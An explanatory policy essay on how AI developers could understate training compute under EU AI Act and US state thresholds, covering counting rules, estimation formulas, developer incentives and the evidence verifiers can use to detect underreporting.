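# How AI developers could underreport training compute, and how it can be detected

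## What a training compute report says and who checks it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have used it to decide which models are subject to special safety requirements, and they mostly rely on developers to report it. A developer underreports if it states a lower figure than the rule requires, whether by lying, leaving something out or stretching the rule's wording. The verifier is the regulator, outside auditor or international inspectorate that checks the figure.

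### Operations, chips and tokens

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. Training runs data through the model, usually text cut into tokens (words or parts of words), and adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. Inference is the use of the trained model to answer users' questions, and it leaves the parameters unchanged. The same chips can do both jobs, which causes much of the difficulty in checking a compute figure. The amount of compute used doesn't distinguish the two either. One answer takes far less compute than a training run, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that answers to hundreds of millions of users can add up to more compute than the training took. Heavy chip use is therefore weak evidence that a developer is training a model.

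Training compute is measured in FLOP, the number of floating-point operations performed. This is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. Nvidia's A100 chip, for example, peaks at 312 trillion operations per second and would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at that speed (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). Real runs are slower than the peak, and the share of it they reach is called utilisation. At 50% utilisation, Nvidia's newer H100 needs about 5.6 million chip-hours to perform 10^25 FLOP, where a chip-hour is one chip reserved or running for an hour. Ten thousand H100s would take a little over three weeks.

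For most large language models, training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so anyone who knows the model's size and the amount of training text can also estimate total training compute without knowing anything about the chips. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, uses this method to estimate 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters.

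### Why the law counts operations

Lawmakers care about a model's capability, but nobody can measure that before the model exists. Developers do know the training compute in advance, because they have to plan and pay for it. Compute also tracks performance. A model's prediction errors fall fairly smoothly as developers add compute, parameters and data, in patterns known as "scaling laws". Practical abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute.

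Heim and Koessler add that training compute is easy to calculate, that outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without seeing trade secrets, and that using it spares small firms, which can't afford large runs. They still want it used only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Compute also becomes a less accurate proxy as algorithms improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months.

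Heim and Koessler say that one advantage of training compute is that it is hard to circumvent, since a developer who uses less of it generally ends up with a weaker model. That seems right about the compute a developer uses, but it doesn't prevent a developer from using the full amount and reporting less.

### The European rule

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a real compute report. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. Cumulative compute includes fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data as well as the main training run. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the EU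 kept the 10^25 threshold when it amended the law in July 2026. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that tens of models would pass the threshold within months. Erben and colleagues propose raising it to 10^26 FLOP, partly to keep the number of models the regulator must review manageable.

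A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of it becoming known that the model will. According to the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate the total before the main training run begins, since they allocate chips by then. So the number in a notification may well be a forecast. The developer gives the number to two significant figures (the guidelines use 2.3 × 10^25 as an example) and explains how it arrived at that figure. It sends both to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, through a confidential channel named in the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

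The guidelines call in particular for the figure and the method, and leave the choice of method to the developer, which gives an official little to check. Erben and colleagues recommend that a notification also give the number and type of chips, their expected utilisation, the length of training and the basic architecture, which would let an official redo the calculation. The Act allows the Commission to set measurement methods that would make the documentation "comparable and verifiable". A formal technical standard seems unlikely soon. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the Commission had not yet asked the standards bodies for one on general-purpose models.

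A developer whose model is below the 10^25 FLOP threshold doesn't have to report its training compute. It must keep technical documentation that covers the compute, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption, and give this to the AI Office on request. A developer that wants to pass as below the threshold can therefore send nothing, and the false figure stays in its own files until somebody asks for them. Even those files may be missing if the developer releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the parameters and the information on architecture and use, because the Act waives the documentation duty for open models unless they pose systemic risk. A developer that understates the compute of an open model can thus also avoid keeping the records that would have exposed the understatement.

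The AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, and it can fine developers. If the Commission learns of a model above the threshold that it was not notified about, it can designate the model itself. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the Commission prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", which are talks between its staff and the developer. The office is small for the job, with 36 people in its evaluation unit according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports it and can send the Commission a formal alert about a model. Erben and colleagues doubt that the Act gives the regulator clear authority over cloud companies' data. Without that data, the AI Office mostly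 compares the developer's statements with each other.

### The American rules

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set the first compute threshold in force anywhere. It required companies to notify the federal government of models they were training or planning to train with more than 10^26 operations, and to share their security measures and safety test results. They also had to report the existence and location of any computing cluster able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second, which would have let the government compare the models reported with the large clusters that existed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending the federal reporting requirement.

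California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. When these developers release a new model, they must publish a report on it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. None of these documents has to include a FLOP figure, and each developer determines for itself whether it has passed the 10^26 threshold.

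New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to bring it close to California's law, with the same 10^26 threshold and a 72-hour limit for reporting safety incidents. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. As in California, training compute determines which developers have duties, but the law does not require a developer to report how much it used. A verifier in either state will therefore usually be checking a company that has published no report and would say, if asked, that its model is below the threshold.

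### Three ways for the figure to be too low

The simplest way to underreport is to give a false figure. For example, a developer's records might add up to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP while its documentation gives 8 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. The verifier at least has a number to check against the chips, the training time and the size of the model. A false figure can also matter above the threshold, because a developer may argue that its model is still not among the most advanced, and the European Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold.

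An omitted run is harder to detect than an understated one, because there is no reported figure to check. A developer might notify the AI Office of its public model and never mention a second, larger one that only its own engineers use. Erben and colleagues rightly treat this as a separate problem from understated compute, since the verifier has to start from the chips and look for hours that weren't spent on any declared model. Whether the omission breaks the law depends on how the developer uses the second model. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies against assuming that the law doesn't cover a model kept in-house. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as placed on the market if the developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others.

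A compute figure can be lawful but misleading when a model is made by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a large model and then 4 × 10^24 to distil it into a small one, a total that properly includes generating the outputs. The EU's counting rules allow the developer to leave the large model's training out of the small one's total, so 4 × 10^24 is the correct figure, but it explains very little about why the small model is so good. This isn't strictly underreporting, and no audit will catch it, because every record agrees with the figure. The regulator can address it by changing the counting rule or by using its power to designate a model based on its capabilities, regardless of compute.

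### Six kinds of evidence

A verifier who doubts a reported figure can check six sources of evidence, most of which appear in Erben and colleagues' survey of verification methods. These sources differ mainly in who holds the evidence and how directly it reflects the computation.

- Billing records are a cloud company's invoices and usage data, which show how many chips a customer had and for how long. They cap what the customer could have trained without showing what it did train, and they are worth less where the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group.
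- Logs are the machine records of which jobs ran on which chips, when, and at what utilisation. They come closest to the computation, but the developer often holds them, and at the scale of 100,000 chips something breaks about every half hour, so a regulator would probably have to work from summaries.
- Inventories are lists of the chips and clusters that a company owns or rents, which a verifier can build from sales records, disclosure rules or boasts (Meta publicly announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s). They show capacity and leave open what the company did with it.
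- Power data are measurements of the electricity that a data centre draws, from which a verifier can infer how long and how hard the chips ran. The measuring is essential: the AI Act lets a developer who doesn't know a model's energy consumption calculate it from the compute, and an energy figure that comes out of the FLOP figure cannot test it.
- Model properties are what a verifier can learn from the finished model, above all its scores on standard tests, from which scaling laws allow a rough estimate of the compute behind it. A model that does much too well for its declared compute deserves questions, though good data, a clever algorithm or distillation could also explain it.
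- Employees of developers and cloud companies may know about a run that appears in no record the verifier has seen, and what it was for. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a Whistleblower Tool through which people who work with model developers can report possible violations securely.

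## Why developers understate, overstate or blur the figure

The AI Office is too small to check every model against every kind of evidence, so it has to choose where to look. It can start by asking who would gain from reporting a figure that is too high or too low. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of technical ways to verify the use of AI chips, found that no existing regime has an independent technical means of confirming reported training compute. Without one, developers' motives matter more in deciding which figures to check.

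### Staying below a threshold

The obvious reason to understate training compute is to avoid the duties that begin at a threshold. Cohere, a model developer, warned in its policy paper *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) that compute thresholds could give developers an incentive to game them. Cohere had an interest in saying so because it was arguing against relying on such thresholds, but its reasoning is sound.

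The incentive to understate compute is much stronger for developers whose models are just above a regulatory threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much compute went into well-known models, puts xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. xAI would have to hide about 98% of that to get under the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI puts Mistral Large and Huawei's Pangu Ultra at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so Mistral or Huawei could get under the threshold by leaving out a tenth. These are outside estimates, not evidence that either company has misreported anything.

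Quite a few models are in that position. Epoch AI lists 33 models that it thinks used at least 10^25 FLOP, and gives a number for 25 of them. Nine of those 25 fall between 1 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI thinks another 22 models are below the 10^25 threshold but can't rule out that they reached it.

Outside estimates are too imprecise to settle these cases. Where a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI often infers the compute from scores on standard tests. When it tried this on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so a verifier who relied on it would have accused Alibaba of underreporting even if it had reported the true figure.

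Leading developers face some of this temptation too, because they also make small models. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini probably used less than 10^25 FLOP. But a leading developer already has the staff and procedures to meet the duties for its largest model, so it gains less by keeping a small model below the threshold. Different models are near the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. GPT-4.5, at an estimated 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, is far above the European threshold and not very far below California's.

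Leading developers don't stay near a threshold for long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a doubling of frontier training compute about every six months, which would take a developer from half of a threshold to twice the threshold in a year. Larger numbers of firms then reach the threshold after them. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027 (about 10 in its slow scenario and 80 in its fast one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The forecast extends trends in spending and chip performance, and assumes that a few models will keep using far more compute than the rest. If it is roughly right, the temptation to understate compute near 10^26 FLOP will pass from a handful of famous companies to dozens of firms that regulators know less well.

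The forecast dates from May 2025, and its accuracy is hard to judge. Training compute has kept rising, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). But one assumption looks too high. Epoch AI expected the yearly number of notable models with a compute estimate to keep growing by 18%, while Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models of all kinds in 2025, down from 98 the year before. (The 2025 count may rise, because Epoch AI's database, which both use, often adds models late.) Outsiders can't say how many models are now above 10^26, because most of the developers concerned no longer publish their training compute. Epoch AI's list of large models gives only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 a figure that high, and its newest entries date from about May 2025.

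### Hiding chips and looking efficient

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. A developer that trained on chips it wasn't allowed to have can't safely publish an honest figure, because anyone can estimate the hardware from the compute and the training time. It has to understate the compute or misdescribe the chips so that its account matches hardware it could lawfully own. This motive applies to runs of any size, so a verifier who looks only near the thresholds will miss some cases. Consistent numbers are weak evidence of honesty, since such a developer would take care to make them consistent.

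A more respectable motive is to look efficient. A company that gets strong results with little compute impresses customers, investors and engineers, and it seldom needs a false number to do so, because a true but narrow one is enough. Inflection, an American developer, said that its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% of the compute of GPT-4. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's compute, so readers had to estimate it to convert the percentage into a figure. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 implies 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP for Inflection-2.5, but Epoch AI lists the model at 10^25 FLOP because Inflection had reported that much for the weaker Inflection-2.

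### DeepSeek's $6 million

The best-known efficiency claim concerns DeepSeek-V3. Its Chinese developer, DeepSeek (2024), reported that the full training cost $5.576 million, which it calculated by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Pre-training, the long main run on general text, made up $5.328 million. Extending the length of text the model could handle added $238,000, and post-training, which refines the model's behaviour, added $10,000.

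In the same passage, DeepSeek states that the sum excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Because the sum is a hypothetical rent for chips, it also leaves out salaries. DeepSeek didn't hide the scope of its figure, and anyone who quotes it as the cost of developing V3 is misquoting it.

The effect of the exclusions is hard to guess because companies divide their spending so differently. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gives breakdowns from two developers. IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, including $2 million for the final pre-training run. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, spent $7–8 million on its model, about 80% of it on the final run. V3 would have cost about $27 million in total with IBM's proportions and about $7 million with Writer's. Neither figure is an estimate of what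 DeepSeek spent, but a verifier can't apply a standard mark-up when the proportions vary this much.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, object to a different omission. They say that V3 relied heavily on distillation from a more powerful model, DeepSeek-R1, and that the published cost left out the training of this teacher model. They infer that the actual costs were "much greater" than $6 million and use the case to argue that accounting rules should count teacher models.

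DeepSeek's own paper supports part of this. It describes distilling reasoning ability from "one of the DeepSeek R1 series models" and reports that V3's reasoning improved notably. But the distillation happened in post-training, after DeepSeek had used 99.8% of the chip-hours it counted. R1 also doesn't appear to be a separate, larger model. Epoch AI counts R1 and V3 as one model in its forecast because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3.

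If the teacher was an R1 of that kind, most of the compute behind it went into V3's own pre-training, which the $5.576 million already includes. The figure would leave out the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that taught the teacher to reason, and the compute used to generate its answers. In a joint article with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a related model, used about a fifth as much compute as its base model's pre-training. That is roughly $1 million at DeepSeek's prices.

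Casper and colleagues are right that the figure omits the teacher model, but that omission alone doesn't justify "much greater". It would if the teacher was an earlier R1 built on some other base model, which DeepSeek's wording allows. Otherwise, the bigger gap is probably the research that DeepSeek openly excluded. The European threshold gave DeepSeek no reason to understate the figure, because V3's main run used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and a fifth more would still be far below 10^25.

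Casper and colleagues sensibly propose that developers justify each estimate and exemption in an itemised report that auditors can check. Nobody would then have to reconstruct the teacher model's training compute from a phrase in a technical paper.

### Reasons to overstate

A developer that is raising money has an incentive to overstate its training compute. A huge training run suggests that it has chips, capital and a strong model on the way, and large customers may prefer a supplier that looks able to keep up. Public claims about clusters can easily be too high without an outright lie, for instance if they include chips that are on order or that serve users.

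Inflated claims matter to a verifier because they can make honest reports look false. Epoch AI's estimates for Grok-2 and Grok-3 rest partly on statements by xAI and Elon Musk, so the estimates would be too high if those statements were inflated. A verifier who estimates compute from test scores has to calibrate the method on models with known compute. If some of those models' developers exaggerated, the method will overestimate compute for other developers, and their truthful reports will seem too low.

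Caution can also lead a developer to overstate its figure. A European notification may rest on a forecast made before training, and a developer that expects a total near 10^25 may round up and accept the duties rather than risk a fine for failing to notify. Large companies with careful lawyers seem most likely to do this.

### Reasons to give no figure

Most developers now publish no figure for training compute. Wan and colleagues scored 13 developers on 100 questions about disclosure, nine of which concerned compute. The average score on those nine was 26%, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney scored zero. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute of their final training run. Developers disclosed least about the models that outsiders believe used the most compute.

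Developers are disclosing less. The average score across all 100 questions fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, though part of the fall reflects a harder test, because Wan and colleagues had replaced more than half of the questions and made others stricter. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, reports that 30% of the companies it approached agreed to submit reports, down from 74%. According to Stanford HAI's 2026 data, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training time for several of their most resource-intensive models. An outsider would need those numbers to calculate the compute independently.

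Wan and colleagues suggest two commercial reasons for the secrecy. Companies have invested heavily in compute and may see it as a competitive advantage, and copyright lawsuits, one of which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, discourage them from discussing their training data. The lawsuits can also make a compute figure sensitive, because anyone who knows it and the model's size can estimate how much text the developer used.

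Developers that withhold the figure, then, are usually being commercially cautious, and their silence is not evidence of cheating. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, for example, disclosed 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. Fear of crossing the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is an unlikely explanation, because the 2024 figure was about a seventeenth of it. Of the 13 companies, 11 withheld the compute of their final run, including some with models so far above the threshold that they had nothing to gain from hiding it. Withholding is so common that it doesn't help a verifier identify dishonest developers.

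Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold the figure when the regulator asks in private. A confidential filing to the AI Office doesn't disclose it to competitors, though a company may still worry about leaks. A developer that publishes nothing but answers the AI Office promptly and in detail is behaving like most of its industry. Officials have much more reason to look closely at one that also withholds its chip counts and training times from them.

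## Deciding what the figure must include

The EU's counting rules leave room for judgement about how to count compute and which work to include in a model's total. Two people can apply the rules honestly to the same training run and get totals on opposite sides of 10^25 FLOP, so a developer can choose the lower one.

The European rules are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). They aren't legally binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

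The annex dates from 18 July 2025 and still seems current. The Commission's page for the guidelines listed no later version in May 2026, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July amendments to the Act, mentions no change to how developers count compute. (Mayer Brown dates the guidelines to 2026, apparently by mistake.) CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports no new counting rules in the AI Office's published answers to common questions. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. A new threshold would not change which compute counts toward it.

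### Two formulas for one run

The European Commission lets developers use any estimation method that is accurate enough, and describes two. The hardware formula is

C = N · L · H · U

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the chips' average utilisation. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

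The token formula is

C ≈ 6 · P · D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the two halves of a training step. In the forward pass, the model processes a token and makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about four. The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

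Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. It uses 10,000 H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, for 30 days at 40% hardware utilisation. The formulas give:

- Token formula: 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP
- Hardware formula: 10,000 × 2,592,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 = 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP

By the token formula the model is below the European threshold, and by the hardware formula it is above. Every input is true.

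Most of the 14% gap probably comes from repeated calculations. The backward pass needs the forward pass's intermediate results, called activations. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them later. Hardware utilisation includes this extra work, but the token formula doesn't. Repeating the entire forward pass would add two operations to the usual six, increasing the total by a third. In this example, repeating about 40% of the forward pass would explain the whole gap.

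The guidelines let developers leave out recomputed activations. If these explain the whole gap, 9.0 × 10^24 is the right answer for this run and the hardware figure is too high. The developer could also get 9.0 × 10^24 from the hardware formula by using model utilisation, which excludes repeated calculations and is about 35% here. The guidelines use the term "GPU utilisation" without specifying which kind. But engineers usually calculate model utilisation from the token formula, so a developer that then uses it in the hardware formula is only redoing the token calculation.

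The token formula also leaves out some computation that should count. A language model compares each token with the others in the text, which is called attention, and the computation this takes per token grows with the length of the text. The guidelines allow the formula for models large enough to make this computation negligible. According to a footnote, a model qualifies if its number of parameters is well above a twelfth of the number of tokens in the text. Any modern language model passes this test by a factor of thousands or more. The test looks like a mistake, because the 2020 scaling-law paper that the guidelines cite uses the model's width in this comparison, meaning how many numbers represent each token inside the model, instead of the number of parameters.

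The difference matters more for longer texts. A 100-billion-parameter model might be about 10,000 wide, in which case attention would add roughly 7% to the total for texts of 8,000 tokens and about double it for texts of 128,000. Developers tend to use very long texts for only a small part of training. If attention accounts for half of the gap in the example, the correct figure is about 9.6 × 10^24.

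A 14% gap is unremarkable. Erben and colleagues compared hardware and token estimates for 23 models and found that the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A developer that calculates both and reports the lower will often reduce its reported compute by more than the developer in this example did.

### Data that a model writes

The guidelines contain two definitions of training compute, so the same model can have two correct figures. For an ordinary general-purpose model, developers count only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, they count cumulative compute, which generally means all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. An official who finds a figure in a developer's files needs to check which definition it follows.

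Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data can push the total above the threshold. Suppose the developer in the example had another model of the same size write 10 trillion tokens of training text and kept the text private. Writing text needs only the forward pass, at two operations per parameter per token, so this took 2 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP. This brings the cumulative total by the token formula to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, while the narrow figure remains 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

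The developer must also count the compute used to generate samples it discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten counts the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find the ten. If our developer kept one trillion of its 10 trillion tokens and counted only those, it would get 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP and believe, or claim to believe, that it was below the threshold.

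However, a developer needn't count failed data-generation experiments whose results it discards. So if it generates 100 samples and keeps ten, the compute for all 100 counts, but if the experiment fails and it discards all 100, none of that compute counts. This distinction between filtering and research makes sense, but a developer that generates data in many batches has some freedom to decide which were "experiments".

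The compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data doesn't count either, because the Commission says such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. That is convincing for machine-written text a developer finds on the web, since nobody could trace the compute behind it, but much less so for data the developer generated and published itself. Read literally, the exclusion would let our developer bring its total back down to 9.0 × 10^24 by publishing the 10 trillion tokens. Few companies would want to give competitors that much training data, but one that already favours open releases might be willing to.

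Casper and colleagues also exempt free resources because anyone can use them, but they noticed this problem. They suggest that regulators might still count resources that the same developer released shortly before starting work on the model, for instance within six months. To deal with published training data, the rule would also have to cover releases during and after training.

Erben and colleagues, who studied the same question for the Commission's own research centre, would count less compute than the Commission does. They would count a computation only if it directly updates the model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. They leave out data that a developer could reuse to train other models. This would apparently exclude the 10 trillion tokens in the example, leaving the model at 9.0 × 10^24.

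Their test does cover AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Its moves were useful mainly to the version of the program that made them. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took about 10^11, so a rule that ignored data generation would miss more than 99% of the compute.

The Commission's rule seems better than leaving out the compute used to generate reusable data, because the count is meant to find capable models, and private data can improve each model trained on it. The argument for leaving that compute out is that if one dataset serves ten models, including it in full for each would count the same operations ten times. The rule still needs a provision for shared datasets, because the guidelines don't explain how to divide the compute among several models. The cautious reading is that each model's total includes all of it.

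Sometimes the developer can't know how much compute an outside model used. When the Allen Institute for AI trained its Tülu 405B model, it collected answers from a pool of outside models and had another capable model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, grade them. The institute couldn't see how many operations OpenAI's chips performed for each grade. In such cases, Casper and colleagues would accept an estimate based on the price of the service and the market value of compute.

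### What developers may leave out

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, published in May 2024, is an earlier attempt to set rules for counting compute. The Forum's members are large AI developers, so they would be applying the rules to themselves. Casper and colleagues call several of its recommendations loopholes. They are not neutral either, since the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, funds two of them and employs the third.

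They propose seven principles instead. A developer would count all the compute and money it spends on a project, except for open resources that others made and work done only to reduce risks to society. It could use reasonable estimates, but would have to file an itemised report. Regulators would set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and update them regularly. Separate thresholds make it harder for a developer to appear small, because cutting compute by paying people to write data raises its costs.

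| Compute spent on | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | No rule | Counts |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Doesn't count | No rule | Counts, unless others released it openly |
| Training a reward model | Doesn't count | No rule | Counts |
| Discarded versions of the model | No explicit rule | Doesn't count | Counts |
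| Recomputed activations | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Evaluations | Doesn't count if purely diagnostic | No rule | Counts, unless only for reducing risks |
| Training the model to refuse criminal requests | Counts | No rule | Doesn't count |

**Distillation.** The Commission has good reason to leave out the compute used to train the teacher, which it calls the parent model. Counting a very large teacher's compute toward its students' totals would put all of them above the threshold, including a tiny model that runs on a phone and poses no special risk. A student's developer may also not know how much compute was used to train a teacher that belongs to another company.

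The argument against this is that the student's total would no longer track its capability. Under the guidelines, a model's total includes another model's training compute if it starts from that model's parameters, but not if it only learns from that model's answers.

The compute used to produce the answers still counts, as it does for other private synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would also count the compute used to produce soft labels, which are the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token. The student learns more from these than from finished text. The guidelines don't mention soft labels, but the general rule seems to cover them.

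**Reward models.** A reward model scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning. Leaving out the compute used to train it is reasonable while that compute stays small, because the reward model doesn't become part of the finished product and a developer can use it for several models. The exclusion will matter more if developers put more compute into judging answers. It covers only the reward model's training, so the compute the main model uses to write answers while it is learning seems to count under the general rule.

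**Research and evaluations.** The reason to exclude exploratory research is that it improves a model only through what people learn from it, and they could have learned the same thing from someone else's paper. Excluding evaluations also avoids penalizing a developer near the threshold for testing its model thoroughly. Casper and colleagues object that developers often train, test and retrain until the model is good enough, which makes testing part of development. They accept that some research will always be hard to assign to one model. Both exclusions depend on the purpose of the work, which the developer describes, so its records should be checked to see whether a run was really research or evaluation.

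**Discarded versions.** Developers often train several versions of a model and keep the best. The Forum leaves out the compute used to train the others because nothing from them is in the final model. Casper and colleagues would include it, since the developer used those versions to find the best one.

The Commission's guidelines have no explicit rule for discarded versions of a model. They exclude research that helps only through what people learn from it, which could cover a failed version. But their reason for counting all 100 samples applies equally to models. If a developer needed five versions to find the best one, the other four were necessary too. Suppose our developer trained five versions of a final stage, each taking 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Including the main run, the total is 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP if only one version counts and 1.15 × 10^25 if all five do, even without the synthetic data.

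The result would be clearer if the developer averaged the five versions' parameters instead of choosing one, because the guidelines require it to count the training of all the parameters it merges. Erben and colleagues worry about the effect of such a rule, because some developers merge models routinely, and a merged model can be assigned the compute of several models without having their combined abilities. Oddly, the developer's duties might depend on whether it averaged its five versions or picked one.

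**Recomputed activations.** The Commission and the Forum both exclude recomputed activations, and their case is strong. If two developers trained identical models, one on chips with plenty of memory and one on chips with little, only the developer with less memory would have to repeat calculations, and the repetition wouldn't improve its model. Casper and colleagues would still count the repeated work, because they want the total to reflect the compute the developer actually used. Counting it would also make verification easier, since chip records include the repetition and a verifier wouldn't have to trust the developer's deduction. Excluding it is right for measuring capability, but the developer should state how much it deducted.

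Casper and colleagues also object to the Forum's view that the method should depend on context. The Forum considers the token formula more precise and the hardware formula good enough for a first estimate. This flexibility is sensible for a model at a hundredth of the threshold, but close to the threshold it lets the developer choose which estimate to report.

The Forum also recommends treating models as one only if the developer has trained them together at some point. A chat model and a separate safety filter would then be two models, which seems fair. But a product could pass each question to one of several specialised models, each just below the threshold, and if those models were never trained together, the developer would not have to add up their compute under the Forum's rule.

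Casper and colleagues are less strict than the Commission about safety training. They exempt it when it doesn't make a model more capable, to avoid discouraging it, while the Commission counts any compute that updates the parameters. They acknowledge that developers might present ordinary improvements as safety work, and want an auditable justification for each exemption.

When to stop counting is also somewhat unclear. The preamble to the AI Act refers to activities that improve a model "prior to deployment", which a developer could read as ending the count on release day. Under the guidelines, however, later development by the same developer is part of the same model, and developers below the threshold are expected to keep monitoring their compute throughout the model's life. A developer that releases a model at 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP and then adds months of reinforcement learning should expect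 the Commission to count the added training.

### The 30% margin

A developer's estimate has to be accurate, in its "best judgement", to within 30% of the figure it reports. If the developer in the example left out its synthetic data entirely, it would report 9.0 × 10^24, and the margin would reach up to 1.17 × 10^25. The correct total of 1.1 × 10^25 would still fall within that margin.

At two significant figures, the highest estimate below the threshold is 9.9 × 10^24, and its margin reaches almost 1.3 × 10^25. Any estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24 has a margin that includes the threshold. A regulator with limited staff could reasonably ask for the full calculation behind every estimate in that range.

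The Commission allows the margin because precise estimates can be difficult, especially before training ends. The margin covers uncertainty, so it doesn't excuse a developer for leaving out 10 trillion tokens it knows it generated. But an official who discovers the missing 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP can't prove a violation from the size of the error alone, and would also have to show what the developer knew.

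The margin doesn't raise the threshold, though. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk whatever the developer estimated. If the developer failed to notify the Commission, its duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. A 20% error is understandable in a forecast, but much harder to defend once the run is over and the developer has its own records.

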